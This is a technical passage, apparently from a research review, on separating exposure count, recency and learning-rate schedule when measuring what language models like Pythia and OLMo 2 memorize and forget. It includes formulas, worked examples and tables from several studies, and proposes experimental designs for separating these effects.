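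Suppose the shuffle places $r$ exposures to a text independently and evenly over a run, with positions measured from 0 (the start) to 1 (the end). The last exposure $L$ comes before position $x$ only if all $r$ exposures do, which has probability $x^r$. Its average position is therefore

$$E[L] = \int_0^1 (1 - x^r)\,dx = \frac{r}{r+1}.$$

Another way to see this is that $r$ random points cut the run into $r+1$ gaps, which are equally long on average. The time since the last exposure is one of those gaps. For a Pythia run of 143,000 steps, the figures are:

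| Exposures | Average position of the last one | Average steps since then | Chance it fell in the final 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 71,500 | 10% |
| 2 | 67% | 47,700 | 19% |
| 4 | 80% | 28,600 | 34% |
| 9 | 90% | 14,300 | 61% |

The same rule holds at an earlier checkpoint if positions are measured as fractions of the training completed by then. The average position of the first exposure is $1/(r+1)$, which gets earlier as $r$ increases, so texts that appear more often also tend to appear sooner.

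The resulting bias can be large. If only the latest exposure mattered and its effect halved every 20,000 steps, texts seen nine times would keep 66% of the initial effect on average at the end of a Pythia run, and texts seen once would keep 20%. A researcher who grouped texts by count alone would find more than three times as much effect after nine exposures as after one, even though the first eight contributed nothing.

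### Holding one of them fixed

To measure the effect of recency, the researcher compares texts that have been seen the same number of times by a given checkpoint but were last seen at different points in training. Those points depend only on the random shuffle of the data, so the comparison is effectively randomized. But when the last exposure is later, the earlier ones tend to be later too. Among texts with four exposures, the first three come on average 45% of the way through the run if the last came at 90%, but 25% if the last came at 50%. Texts seen only once avoid this problem because they have no earlier exposures.

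To measure the effect of repetition, a researcher can compare texts the model saw a few times with texts it saw many times, all last seen within the same narrow window, such as the 1,000 steps before the checkpoint. If the texts are otherwise alike, any difference between the two groups is the effect that earlier exposures still have.

Texts with many copies in a corpus often differ in kind from texts with few. A passage with nine copies, for example, is more likely to be a license or a famous quotation. A researcher can control for this by choosing texts with the same total number of copies and grouping them by how many the shuffle placed before the checkpoint. If a text has four copies and one fell just before the halfway checkpoint, each of the other three had an even chance of coming earlier or later. By that checkpoint, about one eighth of such texts have been seen once, three eighths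 twice, three eighths three times, and one eighth four times. The groups contain the same kind of text and were last seen equally recently, so only the number of exposures differs. The researcher must find every copy, because a missed one puts a text in the wrong group.

The deduplicated Pythia models began a second pass over their data after step 98,787. If each pass had its own shuffle, texts seen once in each pass were last seen after that step, and texts seen only in the first pass were last seen before it. At any checkpoint in the second pass, the two groups have no recency values in common, so they cannot be matched on recency. Comparing them does show the effect of the second exposure, but that effect combines the extra exposure with its recency. Separating the two requires texts with several copies within one pass, or a model of forgetting.

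### A model of adding and forgetting

In the simplest such model, each exposure adds a fixed amount $a$ to a text's log-likelihood, and that amount halves every $h$ steps. For exposures at steps $t_1, t_2, \dots$, the total gain at checkpoint $c$ is

$$G(c) = \sum_{t_j < c} a \cdot 2^{-(c - t_j)/h}.$$

An invented example shows how to fit it. At checkpoint 60,000, a researcher has three groups of texts and has measured how much each group gained relative to unread texts, in nats per token:

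| Group | Steps of exposure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 0.020 |
| B | 40,000 | 0.010 |
| C | 30,000 and 50,000 | 0.025 |

Groups A and B each had one exposure. B's was 10,000 steps older and its gain is half as large, so the half-life $h$ is 10,000 steps. A's exposure was one half-life ago, so the initial amount $a$ was 0.040. We can check both values against group C. Its older exposure was three half-lives ago and should contribute 0.005, and its newer one was one half-life ago and should contribute 0.020. The sum matches the measured 0.025.

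Of the 0.015 difference between B and C, 0.010 comes from recency (the gap between B and A) and 0.005 from the extra exposure (the gap between A and C). Comparing B with C by count alone would attribute the full 0.015 to the second exposure.

A poor fit can help show which assumptions are wrong. If C had gained 0.035, that would suggest that exposures reinforce each other or that repetition slows forgetting. If texts from step 10,000 still showed a gain of 0.005, instead of the predicted 0.001 or so, that would suggest that part of the effect is permanent or that forgetting slows with age. The fitted model also treats all exposures as equally strong, although in most runs later updates are smaller. With real data, a researcher would fit the model to thousands of texts at several checkpoints and test its predictions on texts left out of the fit.

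A single half-life is probably too simple a description of forgetting. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues tracked the effect of each inserted document from the first checkpoint after its insertion. On average, 68% of the effect at that checkpoint remained after 1,000 to 2,000 further updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, the figures imply half-lives of about 2,700, 3,700 and 5,800 updates, so forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. Only documents inserted early had 12,000 updates of training left, so the pooled figures exaggerate this pattern if the model forgot documents inserted at different times at different rates.

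Under the additive model, if the shuffle places every exposure at random, each one contributes the same amount on average, whatever the text's count. The average gain is then proportional to the count, however fast the model forgets. With rapid forgetting, most texts with eight copies would show no gain at the end of training and a few would show a large one, but their average gain would still be eight times that of texts with one copy. A linear rise in average gain with count therefore supports additivity but doesn't show that the effects of old exposures last.

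### Repetition under experimental control

Banaei and colleagues set the number of copies themselves, so popularity or boilerplate can't explain their results. They inserted some arXiv papers once and others up to 32 times:

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Effect per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 0.0232 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 0.0198 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 0.0201 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 0.0199 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 0.0205 |
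| 32 | 0.7258 | 0.0227 |

Each additional copy of a text lowers its loss by about the same amount. When the team fitted the effect as a power of the number of copies, the exponent was 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.04. This linear trend can't continue indefinitely, because a text's probability can't exceed one, which corresponds to a loss of zero. At 0.0227 nats per token per copy, a text with a loss of 2 nats per token would reach zero after about 88 copies.

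Earlier exposures must have contributed to the effect, not just the latest one. Among groups of documents inserted once, the largest average effect at the first checkpoint afterwards was 0.0843. The final effect for papers with 32 copies was more than eight times as large. That estimate comes from only 40 pairs, but an error large enough to explain the difference is implausible.

The experiment also included 60 pairs in which the four copies of a paper all fell within 1% of the run, or about 240 updates. If a repeated copy has less effect soon after the previous one, these papers should have gained less than papers with four widely spaced copies. Their final average gain was 0.0757, compared with 0.0802 for the widely spaced papers, a difference well within the noise for samples of this size.

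The results were much the same when the team reinserted Wikipedia pages whose content was already in both stages of the training data. One additional copy raised the likelihood by 0.0164, almost as much as a first exposure did for new Wikipedia pages (0.0182), and four raised it by 0.0669. A much earlier exposure apparently weakened the effect of a new one only slightly.

Chang and colleagues (2024), the KAIST team that added invented facts to OLMo's training, spaced the insertions about 100 steps apart. This regular spacing helps separate count from recency. The last exposure is equally old fifty steps after a fact's third insertion and fifty steps after its sixth, so the difference between the two scores reflects the number of exposures, apart from any effect of the short stretch of training in between. In *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, a paper on copyright and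 model design, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) summarize several experiments that continued a model's training in this way. Memorization of a text peaked when the model trained on it or on related text, then decayed.

### Facts in natural text

Researchers usually can't control how often a real fact appears in training data, so most studies of facts relate a model's accuracy to how often the fact appeared. Biderman and colleagues did this at successive checkpoints of the deduplicated Pythia models, using arithmetic problems and general-knowledge questions. Each arithmetic problem combined a number from 0 to 99 with one from 1 to 50, and they compared accuracy for each first number with how often that number appeared. For the general-knowledge questions, they counted the training sequences that contained all the important names in the question and its answer.

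As described earlier, the larger models showed a link between a term's count and accuracy only after about step 65,000. In a shuffled run, every term's count grows at roughly the same rate, so the ranking of terms by frequency barely changes between step 30,000 and step 100,000, and a change in relative frequency is unlikely to be the cause. The larger models more probably became able to use what they had accumulated. However, models of all sizes saw the data in the same order, so something in the data around that step could also have changed several models at once. Nobody has trained large Pythia models on another order to check.

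Recency matters little for the arithmetic result because numbers below 100 appear in nearly every batch, so the last exposure is always recent. For rare names in the general-knowledge questions, however, count and recency are still correlated.

Gottesman and colleagues came closer to separating frequency from recency in LMEnt, because their index gives the training step of every mention of an entity. They tested their 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps with PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from obscure to famous. In each interval between tests, they counted the text chunks that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer. They called a fact learned if the model's answer went from wrong to right over the interval, and forgotten if it went from right to wrong.

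Frequent facts were learned more often, but they were also forgotten more often. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 mentions and learned 8% of those with one to ten. The higher forgetting among frequent facts may be mostly because the model had learned more of them, and it can forget only what it has learned. If a model has learned 600 of 1,000 frequent facts and 100 of 1,000 rare ones, and then forgets a tenth of what it learned in each group, it loses 60 frequent facts and ten rare ones. Some apparent forgetting is noise, since answers near the border between right and wrong can flip without any relevant change in the data.

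The share of facts learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps. Recency can't easily explain this, because the team always tested facts at the end of the interval in which they appeared. The total number of mentions might explain it. A fact mentioned ten times per interval has appeared fifty times by the end of the fifth, but the analysis by interval puts it in the same frequency group as in the first. The peak also varied by type of fact, falling between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for questions about countries and between 60,000 and 80,000 for questions about religion.

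Testing at fixed intervals doesn't fully equalize recency across facts either. Over a 20,000-step interval, a fact mentioned five times was last mentioned about 3,300 steps before the test on average, and a fact mentioned 1,000 times about 20 steps before. A researcher could use LMEnt's index to select facts whose last mentions are equally old, then compare their earlier mention counts.

Mentions also differ in how explicit they are. Among facts with more than 1,000 mentions, those the model got right had a larger share of training steps that named both entities explicitly, rather than referring to either by a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". Counting all mentions equally will obscure the relationship between exposure and accuracy.

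Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest count-based study of facts in OLMo, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They tested 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages on a 7B model, at checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000 and every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000. They measured a fact's frequency as the number of documents in the corpus that contained both its subject and its object. They conclude that frequency is the main driver of recall. At steps 5,000 and 10,000, log frequency was only weakly correlated with the probability of a correct answer. By step 30,000 the correlation was 0.95, and at step 400,000 it was 0.93.

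Correlations that high describe averages over facts with similar frequency and are less informative about single facts. Liu and colleagues also predicted that the model would answer correctly only when a fact's frequency exceeded a threshold, choosing the best threshold for each language. These predictions were right for 60% to 84% of facts. In English they were right 82% of the time, but the model answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done nearly as well. In Arabic, almost all the errors were facts that the model recalled despite a low count, as would happen if the rule nearly always predicted failure.

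Many of the rare facts that the model recalled in languages other than English also appeared often in English. The study attributes their recall to transfer from English, mainly for facts involving names. In effect, the model had seen these facts many more times than they appeared in the other language.

The frequencies come from the whole corpus, so they can't separate how often a fact was seen from how recently. By step 30,000 the model had trained on about 125 billion tokens, around 7% of its total at step 400,000. A fact that appeared in 12 documents by step 400,000 would, on average, have appeared in fewer than one by step 30,000. Using the known data order to recount the documents at each checkpoint would show which rare facts the model had already trained on, and how long ago.

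### Re-exposure in stages

Fine-tuning experiments can set the order of exposures deliberately instead of shuffling the data. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on six sets of questions and answers, going through each set five times before moving to the next. The sets covered 16,000 real people in total, each given an invented name so that the model couldn't draw on earlier knowledge. The learning rate was constant, which removes one of the usual complications.

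The team then asked the finished model a new type of question about each name and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They averaged these over the names in each set. The six averages lay in exactly the order of training along one direction in activation space. A simple classifier trained on the activations could tell names in the first set from names in the sixth with more than 90% accuracy, even for names left out of the classifier's training.

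All six sets had the same number of exposures, so count can't explain their order. Either time since first exposure or time since last exposure could, because both give the same ranking. To separate them, the team added a seventh stage that repeated one of the earlier sets. That set's average moved to the "most recent" end, although the date of its first exposure hadn't changed. The direction therefore doesn't track time since first exposure.

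The repeated set also had ten passes by then and the others had five, so this test on its own doesn't separate recency from count. Another test suggests that count matters too. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave one stage 15 passes instead of five, its average moved further toward the recent end. Repeating an old set while giving the others five extra passes early on would equalize the totals, so the sets would differ only in recency.

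A final stage of 30 passes over all six sets mixed together left every set with the same number of exposures and an equally recent last exposure. The averages nevertheless stayed in the same order, and the classifier could still separate the first set from the sixth with about 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The mixed stage lasted about 15,000 updates, compared with 2,500 for the six original stages together. When the team mixed the sets from the beginning, accuracy was 50%, so the remaining signal came from the original order.

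The count-and-decay model can't easily account for this. Under that model, the effects of the early exposures should have faded during the mixed stage, and any permanent part should be equal across sets with equal counts. But accuracy fell during the first few passes and then stayed nearly flat. The team notes that an average over the times of all exposures doesn't seem to fit either, since that average kept changing while the signal did not. They suggest that nothing in training pushes the model to remove a difference that doesn't interfere with the task. If so, an exposure's effect would depend on what the model had already learned at the time, as well as on how long ago the exposure occurred. The classifier may also exaggerate the remaining difference, because it can combine thousands of activations to detect a very small one.

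A weaker signal about individual examples did disappear. In a separate test, every name appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Classifiers could identify a question's stage with only about 60% accuracy, and not at all after mixed training. The lasting signal may therefore come from the model's representation of a person, built from several examples, rather than from its memory of any one text. It is unclear whether anything similar happens in pretraining, where the data is shuffled rather than presented in blocks.

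### Sources that developers repeat on purpose

Developers often repeat sources that they consider valuable. The Pile's creators included some high-quality sources, such as Wikipedia, up to three times. Comparing Wikipedia pages with ordinary web pages would not isolate the effect of the extra copies, because the sources differ in far more than count. Wei and colleagues measured the average loss of Pythia 6.9B on the least predictable 20% of tokens in each document. On test documents, which the model had not been trained on, this was 5.40 for Wikipedia and 6.95 for web text from Common Crawl. That gap of 1.55 was not due to exposure, and it is many times larger than any plausible effect of two additional copies.

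Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing documents within each source. The Pile's creators had randomly divided the documents into training and test sets, so a Wikipedia page in the training set had a weight of three and a comparable page in the test set had a weight of zero. For each of the 22 sources, the team scored the first 256 tokens of up to 1,000 documents from each set.

The differences were small. For Wikipedia, training lowered the loss on the hardest tokens by 0.024, but the confidence interval ran from a reduction of 0.144 to an increase of 0.095. The intervals excluded zero for only three sources, and the largest reduction was 0.449, for the Enron emails. The team concluded that slight duplication had almost no effect on memorization.

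The data don't support that strong a conclusion. In OLMo 2, three exposures would add about 0.07 nats per token to the average log-likelihood. The measures and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but an effect of that size would fit inside the interval for Wikipedia. Narrowing that interval to plus or minus 0.02 would take about 36 times as many documents. The training documents also had the lower loss in 18 of the 22 sources. If exposure had no effect, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time, so a small real effect is more likely than none.

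The estimate compares three copies of a page with zero, so it combines the effect of including the page at all with the effect of repeating it. A developer deciding whether to upweight pages would want to know the effect of repetition alone. If each copy adds the same amount, two thirds of the difference would come from the second and third copies. Testing whether this is true requires either randomly assigning pages from the same source to appear once or three times, or comparing the existing pages partway through training, when the shuffle has delivered one copy of some and all three copies of others.

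Counting exact copies also understates how often a model sees some content, because similar texts repeat it. For the average snippet in each source, Wei and colleagues counted similar snippets in a 4.4% sample of the Pile, and sources with more of them tended to have a lower loss. They used this relationship to predict how much loss would rise if each source were removed, and the largest predicted increases were for court opinions and biomedical papers. With only 22 sources and no random assignment, the relationship could reflect formulaic writing as easily as repeated exposure. The OLMo 2 experiment gives better evidence that related text matters, because arXiv papers that neither model had trained on still gained 0.042 nats per token when the team inserted other arXiv papers. Training on a paper once added another 0.023. A text with an exposure count of one may therefore have had many partial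 exposures through related texts, and texts on popular subjects will have had the most. Comparing texts within a narrow source, with texts from that source that the model didn't train on as the baseline, removes the part of this effect that they share.

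## Separating recency from the learning-rate schedule

In most runs the learning rate falls as training goes on, so even texts that a model saw exactly once differ both in age (how long ago the model saw them) and in the learning rate at that point. The model has had little time to forget a text from near the end of training, but it also made only a small update on that text. Scores from the final checkpoint of a single run can't separate these effects, because the step at which a text appeared determines both its age and its learning rate. Including both variables in a regression doesn't help, because any separation would come from the assumed shape of the curves and not from the data.

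The learning rate also affects both the size of the update a text produces and the size of the later updates that can erase its effect. A low rate near the end of training therefore weakens a text's initial effect but helps preserve what the model has just learned. Lesci and colleagues found that Pythia retained its most recent batches best, which could be because few updates followed them, because those updates were small, or both.

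### How much of an update survives

Part of this can be worked out exactly. AdamW, the optimizer behind most language models, uses weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights after step $t$, $\eta_t$ for the learning rate, $\lambda$ for the strength of the weight decay, and $u_t$ for the direction that the optimizer computes from the batch. Then

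$$\theta_t = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta_t u_t.$$

The batch at step $t$ adds $-\eta_t u_t$ to the weights. The next step multiplies everything already in the weights, including that addition, by $1 - \eta_{t+1}\lambda$, and each later step does the same with its own rate. After the last step $T$, the amount of $u_t$ left in the weights is

$$s_t = \eta_t \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j\lambda).$$

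If a model trains for three steps with an exaggerated weight decay of 1 and a constant learning rate of 0.1, the amounts of the three updates that remain at the end are 0.081, 0.090 and 0.100, so the last update counts most. If the learning rate instead falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to 0.01, the amounts are about 0.094, 0.050 and 0.010, and the first update counts most.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) uses the same expression, up to a constant, to predict which training data a model will retain. The table applies the expression to a realistic run, with settings from *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a suite of models built for research on memorization. The shorter Hubble runs had 48,000 updates, a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a weight decay of 0.1. The table gives the surviving amount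 as a fraction of a full-size update, ignoring the short warm-up. The Hubble models used the cosine schedule, and the other two columns are for comparison.

| Position of the update in the run | Constant rate | Cosine, falling to a tenth | Linear, falling to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
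| 90% | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |

With a constant learning rate, later updates always survive better. With either falling schedule, the surviving amount is largest for updates made about a quarter to a third of the way through training and smaller for later ones, because the updates shrink faster than weight decay removes the older ones. Based on this formula alone, a model trained with a cosine schedule should retain text from the first half of training much better than text from the last tenth.

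### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures how much of an old update is still in the weights, but not whether that remnant still lowers the loss on the text that produced it. Other training data can push the weights the opposite way, as Eichin and colleagues found for heavily repeated passages in Pythia. The rest of the model also changes, so an update that once helped with a text may no longer help. Bergsma and colleagues call this minimizer drift, meaning that the weights that would give the lowest loss on a batch keep changing after the model has trained on it.

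Without weight decay ($\lambda = 0$), the product equals 1 and the surviving amount is the learning rate at the time of the update. No update fades, so any forgetting has to come from overwriting and drift, which this calculation leaves out.

To allow for this, Bergsma and colleagues multiply the square root of the surviving amount by $x^m$, where $x$ is the fraction of the run completed when the text appears and $m$ is an exponent they fit to data. Suppose $m$ is 3. With the cosine schedule in the table, the predicted retention, in arbitrary units, is 0.01 for text a quarter of the way through, 0.08 at the halfway point and 0.32 at the end, which reverses the table's ranking. With the linear schedule, predicted retention rises similarly until about 86% of the run, then falls to zero as the last updates shrink to nothing.

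They fitted a rule for $m$ on models with 111 million parameters and used it to predict the shape of the retention curve in models with up to 3.3 billion parameters. The predicted and measured curves correlated at about 0.98, which is good evidence that the two factors capture the shape. However, the power of $x$ is mostly a convenient description of drift, and a correlation doesn't measure the absolute size of the effect.

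### A flat line at the end of mid-training

The OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows that a final checkpoint can be misleading about how much a model forgets. They inserted documents throughout a stage in which the learning rate fell linearly to zero, so they could test whether earlier documents had less effect by the end of the stage. Over the first 90% of the stage, inserting a document 1,000 updates later raised its final effect by only 0.00036 nats per token. Over 20,000 updates this adds up to about 0.007, or a third of the average effect. Someone who saw only these results could conclude that the model forgets very little, even after another 45 billion tokens of training.

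The team then scored the same documents at every saved checkpoint and aligned the scores by when each document was inserted. At the last checkpoint before insertion, the average effect was within 0.0011 of zero in every group, as expected. After insertion, it jumped and then began to decline. Since both models trained on identical data after each inserted copy, the decline cannot come from the control model catching up.

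| Inserted | Effect at the next checkpoint (nats per token) | Share left at the end of the stage | Implied final effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | At most 21% | About 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | At most 82% | About 0.018 |

The early documents started with almost four times the effect but kept about a quarter as large a share of it, so both groups ended with about the same effect. The line at the end of the stage was nearly flat because documents inserted later had a much smaller initial effect but kept a much larger share of it. The line was not perfectly flat, since the average final effect over all the documents was 0.0221, so those inserted between updates 4,000 and 20,000 must have ended at roughly 0.024.

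The shares are upper bounds because the first checkpoint after an insertion came 495 updates later on average, after some forgetting. For example, if the true initial effect of the early documents were 0.12 instead of 0.0843, the share left at the end would be 15%. The bias is probably larger for the early documents, since the updates just after their insertion were bigger.

Weight decay can explain only a small part of the loss. Even if the learning rate started at Hubble's peak, which is high for a stage that begins late in training, and declined linearly over 23,852 steps, a weight decay of 0.1 would leave 62% of an update. The measured share remaining was 21% or less, so overwriting and drift must account for most of the forgetting.

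Banaei and colleagues attribute the smaller initial effect of late documents to the falling learning rate. They are very likely right about the direction, but the effect didn't fall in proportion to the learning rate. If the insertions were evenly spread, the average learning rate was more than ten times higher for the early group than for the late one, while the measured effect was only about four times larger. The delay before the first measurement explains some of this gap. The model had also trained on most of the mid-training data by the time it reached the late documents, and the experiment can't separate the time of insertion from what the model had already seen.

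A different schedule would probably have changed the result. With a constant rate, there would be no reason for the initial effects to differ so much, and the final scores would directly reflect differences in forgetting, with late documents well ahead. If the rate had fallen to nearly zero halfway through the stage, the late documents would have had almost no effect. The team warns against applying the flat result to runs with different schedules. The result also doesn't establish whether Pythia or the first OLMo models forgot early text, since those models had different schedules and started from random weights.

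### Scoring old batches with the final weights

Comparing whole runs with different schedules gets around part of the problem. Bergsma and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Cerebras, did this in 2025 with what they call a training re-evaluation curve. They take the finished model, with weights $\theta_T$, and compute its loss on each batch $B_t$ it trained on, in the original order:

$$L_{\text{re}}(t) = L(B_t;\, \theta_T).$$

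In a well-shuffled run with a constant data mixture, a dip in the curve marks text that the model has retained better. The curve comes from the final checkpoint alone, so within one run it can't separate a text's age from the learning rate at which the model saw it. However, the team computed nearly 600 curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, with many schedules, batch sizes and weight decays.

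One schedule separates recency from learning rate especially well. It kept the rate high for the first 70% of training (after the warm-up), then cut it to 1% of its peak. Loss on new text fell quickly after the cut, as usually happens when the rate drops. But the re-evaluation curve rose, meaning that the model retained text from just before the cut better than text from the last 30% of the run. If recency were all that mattered, the curve should have kept falling until the end.

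Recency still mattered. In a run whose learning rate rose and fell several times, the curve returned to its baseline where the rate had reached zero and dipped where the rate had been high, but the same swings barely affected the curve early in training. A text seen at a high learning rate can therefore have a lasting effect, but that effect still fades if enough training follows.

The team also compared this run with one that had a long constant phase. The two schedules were identical for the last 20% of training, with the same data, peak rate, batch size and weight decay. After a short transition, the curves over that stretch matched closely, so the earlier differences in schedule seem to have had little lasting effect. This result is useful for comparing late texts across runs, though it comes from a single pair of models.

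### Moving the data instead of reading the curve

A re-evaluation curve measures only how well the model predicts old training text. To test whether the dips matter for anything else, Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models on 45 billion tokens of general text and 5 billion tokens of a blend rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the code blend in a different tenth of the run. They then measured each model's loss on unseen code.

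Under all three schedules, the best model was the one trained with the code blend placed where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. With the sudden cut, this was before the learning rate dropped, not at the end. There was apparently only one run for each position, so small differences between neighboring tenths could be noise, but the agreement across the three schedules makes the main result fairly convincing. The absolute height of the curve was less informative, because two schedules could reach a similar loss on old text and still differ in how well the models did on new text.

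When the team continued training a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had already seen 900 billion tokens, with the learning rate again falling to zero, the curve was low about halfway through the new phase and returned to its baseline by the end. OLMo 2's mid-training showed a similar pattern, with documents from the middle ending slightly above those from either end. When training starts from a model that has already seen a lot of data, the model may drift less after it sees early text, so the effects of the larger early updates are more likely to last.

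When the learning rate is very low at the end of training, a model can retain almost nothing from the text it sees then. Meta tried finishing the training of Llama 3 models on problems from GSM8k, a set of grade-school math questions, and MATH, a harder set. The 8-billion-parameter model improved a lot, but the 405-billion-parameter model didn't. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final phase covered only 40 million tokens, or about three updates, with a learning rate falling from 0.0000008 to zero. Those updates could hardly have changed the model. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has retrained the model to check it, and the larger model, being stronger, may also have had less to gain from such problems.

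### Hubble's phased insertions

Wei and colleagues (Wei also led the copyright study of Pythia) instead kept the learning-rate schedule fixed and varied when the text appeared. They inserted book passages, biographies, test questions and other material into the training data of 1-billion-parameter models, randomly assigning each item between 0 and 256 copies. In four of the models, all the insertions fell within one quarter of training, and in two more they fell within one half.

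The model with insertions in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. The model with insertions in the last quarter had memorized more than a model with the same material spread over the whole run. Intermediate checkpoints showed the same rise and fall as in OLMo 2. Scores for passages with 256 copies climbed during the insertions, peaked when they stopped and then declined.

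The evenly spread model differs from the other four in spacing as well as timing. It saw one of the 256 copies every 188 updates, while the models that saw all the copies within one quarter of the run saw one about every 47. Those four models share the same spacing, so comparing them with each other gives better evidence that late text leaves a stronger trace.

The effect of the learning rate on the size of the original updates can't explain why the late text did better, because it would favor the early text. By the survival formula, updates from the first quarter of a Hubble run keep about three times as much weight as those from the last quarter, but the final model had forgotten the text they came from. The experiment doesn't settle whether the late text did better because fewer updates followed it or because the updates that followed were small. At least 12,000 updates followed text from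 the third quarter, but their learning rates add up to only about as much as 1,700 updates at the peak rate.

The saved checkpoints could narrow this down without any new training. Three of the models can each be scored exactly 12,000 updates after their insertions stopped:

| Insertions in | Checkpoint to score | Updates since the insertions stopped | The same, in full-size updates |
|---|---|---|---|
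| First quarter | 24,000 | 12,000 | About 8,600 |
| Second quarter | 36,000 | 12,000 | About 4,600 |
| Third quarter | 48,000 | 12,000 | About 1,700 |

If forgetting depends only on the number of updates, all three models should have kept a similar share of their peak. If it depends on the total learning rate, the first should have lost the most. The models also differ in their stage of development, so a trend in the expected direction would be suggestive but not conclusive.

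Based on their results, Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training, which is reasonable for a run like theirs. In OLMo 2's mid-training, early placement would have made almost no difference to the finished model. If the learning rate were cut suddenly, the late texts that left the weakest traces would be those seen after the cut. A developer would therefore need to work out the best place for such data from the schedule of each run.

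### Facts learned while the rate is lowest

Facts may follow a different pattern from exact text. Gottesman and colleagues found that the share of facts the LMEnt models went from getting wrong to getting right was highest in the last interval between tests, when the learning rate was lowest. This appears to conflict with the idea that a model learns less from small updates.

There are several ways to reconcile them. A lower learning rate usually makes a model better at predicting text of every kind, so an answer that was already close to correct may become correct without help from the mentions in that interval. The model also overwrites less during the interval, so a fact mentioned near the start of the interval is more likely to last until the test. Mentions also accumulate over training, which could add to both effects.

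A useful control would be facts with no mentions in the interval. If the model also answers questions about these facts correctly more often at the end, the improvement is at least partly a general effect of the lower learning rate. If it improves only on the mentioned facts, that would suggest recent exposures matter, although the falling rate might still be what makes them effective. Some types of question peak at earlier intervals, which is evidence against the schedule being the only cause, since it was the same for all questions. For now, the result is weak evidence that a low learning rate helps a model learn facts from new text.

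### Lining texts up by their own exposure

For a released suite, the easiest improvement is to score texts at many checkpoints, as Banaei and colleagues did. The researcher then plots the effect, measured relative to text the model has not been trained on, against the number of updates since exposure, with separate curves for texts from early, middle and late in training. This separates the effect's initial size from how quickly it faded.

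In Pythia, a researcher can easily reduce the delay before the first measurement by keeping only sequences from the last 100 updates before a checkpoint, rather than all the text between two checkpoints. This reduces the average delay from about 500 updates to 50 and still leaves about 102,000 sequences per checkpoint.

Plotting the same curves against the total learning rate since exposure is also useful. If the early and late curves differ when age means the number of updates but coincide when it means the total learning rate, that would suggest that the amount of later updating drives forgetting. But in a single run, the date of exposure fixes both the learning rate at that moment and how developed the model was, so either could explain a difference in the initial effects.

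### Using a constant phase

Some developers use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a final phase, the cooldown. Every update in the constant phase uses the same learning rate. If texts seen recently score higher at a checkpoint from this phase than texts seen earlier in the phase, the schedule can't be the reason.

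The constant phase also lets researchers test directly whether the model's stage of development matters. They can compare texts seen early in the phase with texts seen late in it, measuring the effect of each 1,000 updates after exposure. Both groups are then equally recent and were seen at the same learning rate, so a difference suggests that the state of the model matters (or that the data changed, if the order isn't random). The checkpoints have to come from before the cooldown, because by the end of training the early texts would again be less recent than the late ones.

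Pythia and the first OLMo models have no constant-rate phase, since their learning rates fell for nearly the whole run after the warm-up. A researcher can create a short one by restarting training from a checkpoint and holding the rate at its current value.

### Branching several cooldowns from one checkpoint

The most informative design starts several runs from the same checkpoint and gives them identical batches in the same order, with only the learning rate differing. Suppose the checkpoint is at step 50,000 of a constant phase. One branch keeps the rate constant for another 5,000 steps, and the other lowers it linearly to zero. The researcher then looks at text from step 49,500, just before the split, and from step 54,500, near the end:

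| Text from step | Branch | Learning rate at exposure | Updates since exposure | Later updating, in full-size updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,500 | Constant | 100% | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 49,500 | Cooldown | 100% | 5,500 | 3,000 |
| 54,500 | Constant | 100% | 500 | 500 |
| 54,500 | Cooldown | 10% | 500 | 25 |

The text from step 49,500 had the same exposure in both branches, and the same number of updates followed. If its effect is stronger at the end of the cooldown than at the end of the constant branch, the smaller later updates must have preserved it better. In the constant branch, the model trained on both texts with full-size updates, so the difference between them shows the effect of recency without a change in learning rate.

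The text from step 54,500 is harder to interpret at the end of the runs, because the lower learning rate in the cooldown branch weakened both the initial exposure and the later overwriting. Saving an extra checkpoint immediately after that step in both branches would show the size of the initial effect before later training overwrites it. Each branch needs its own baseline of unread text, since lowering the learning rate improves scores on that text too.

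A second cooldown from a later checkpoint would add the missing comparison between stages of the model's development. If the researcher reuses the same batches, leaving out texts that the model trained on between the two checkpoints, the learning rate and age of each exposure stay the same while the starting model changes. With OLMo 2 1B's batch size, each 5,000-step branch takes about 10 billion tokens, a fifth of the model's mid-training. Shorter branches would use less compute, but they would leave less time for forgetting, so detecting it would require more texts.

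## Testing broad dispositions, and why document timing rarely reaches them

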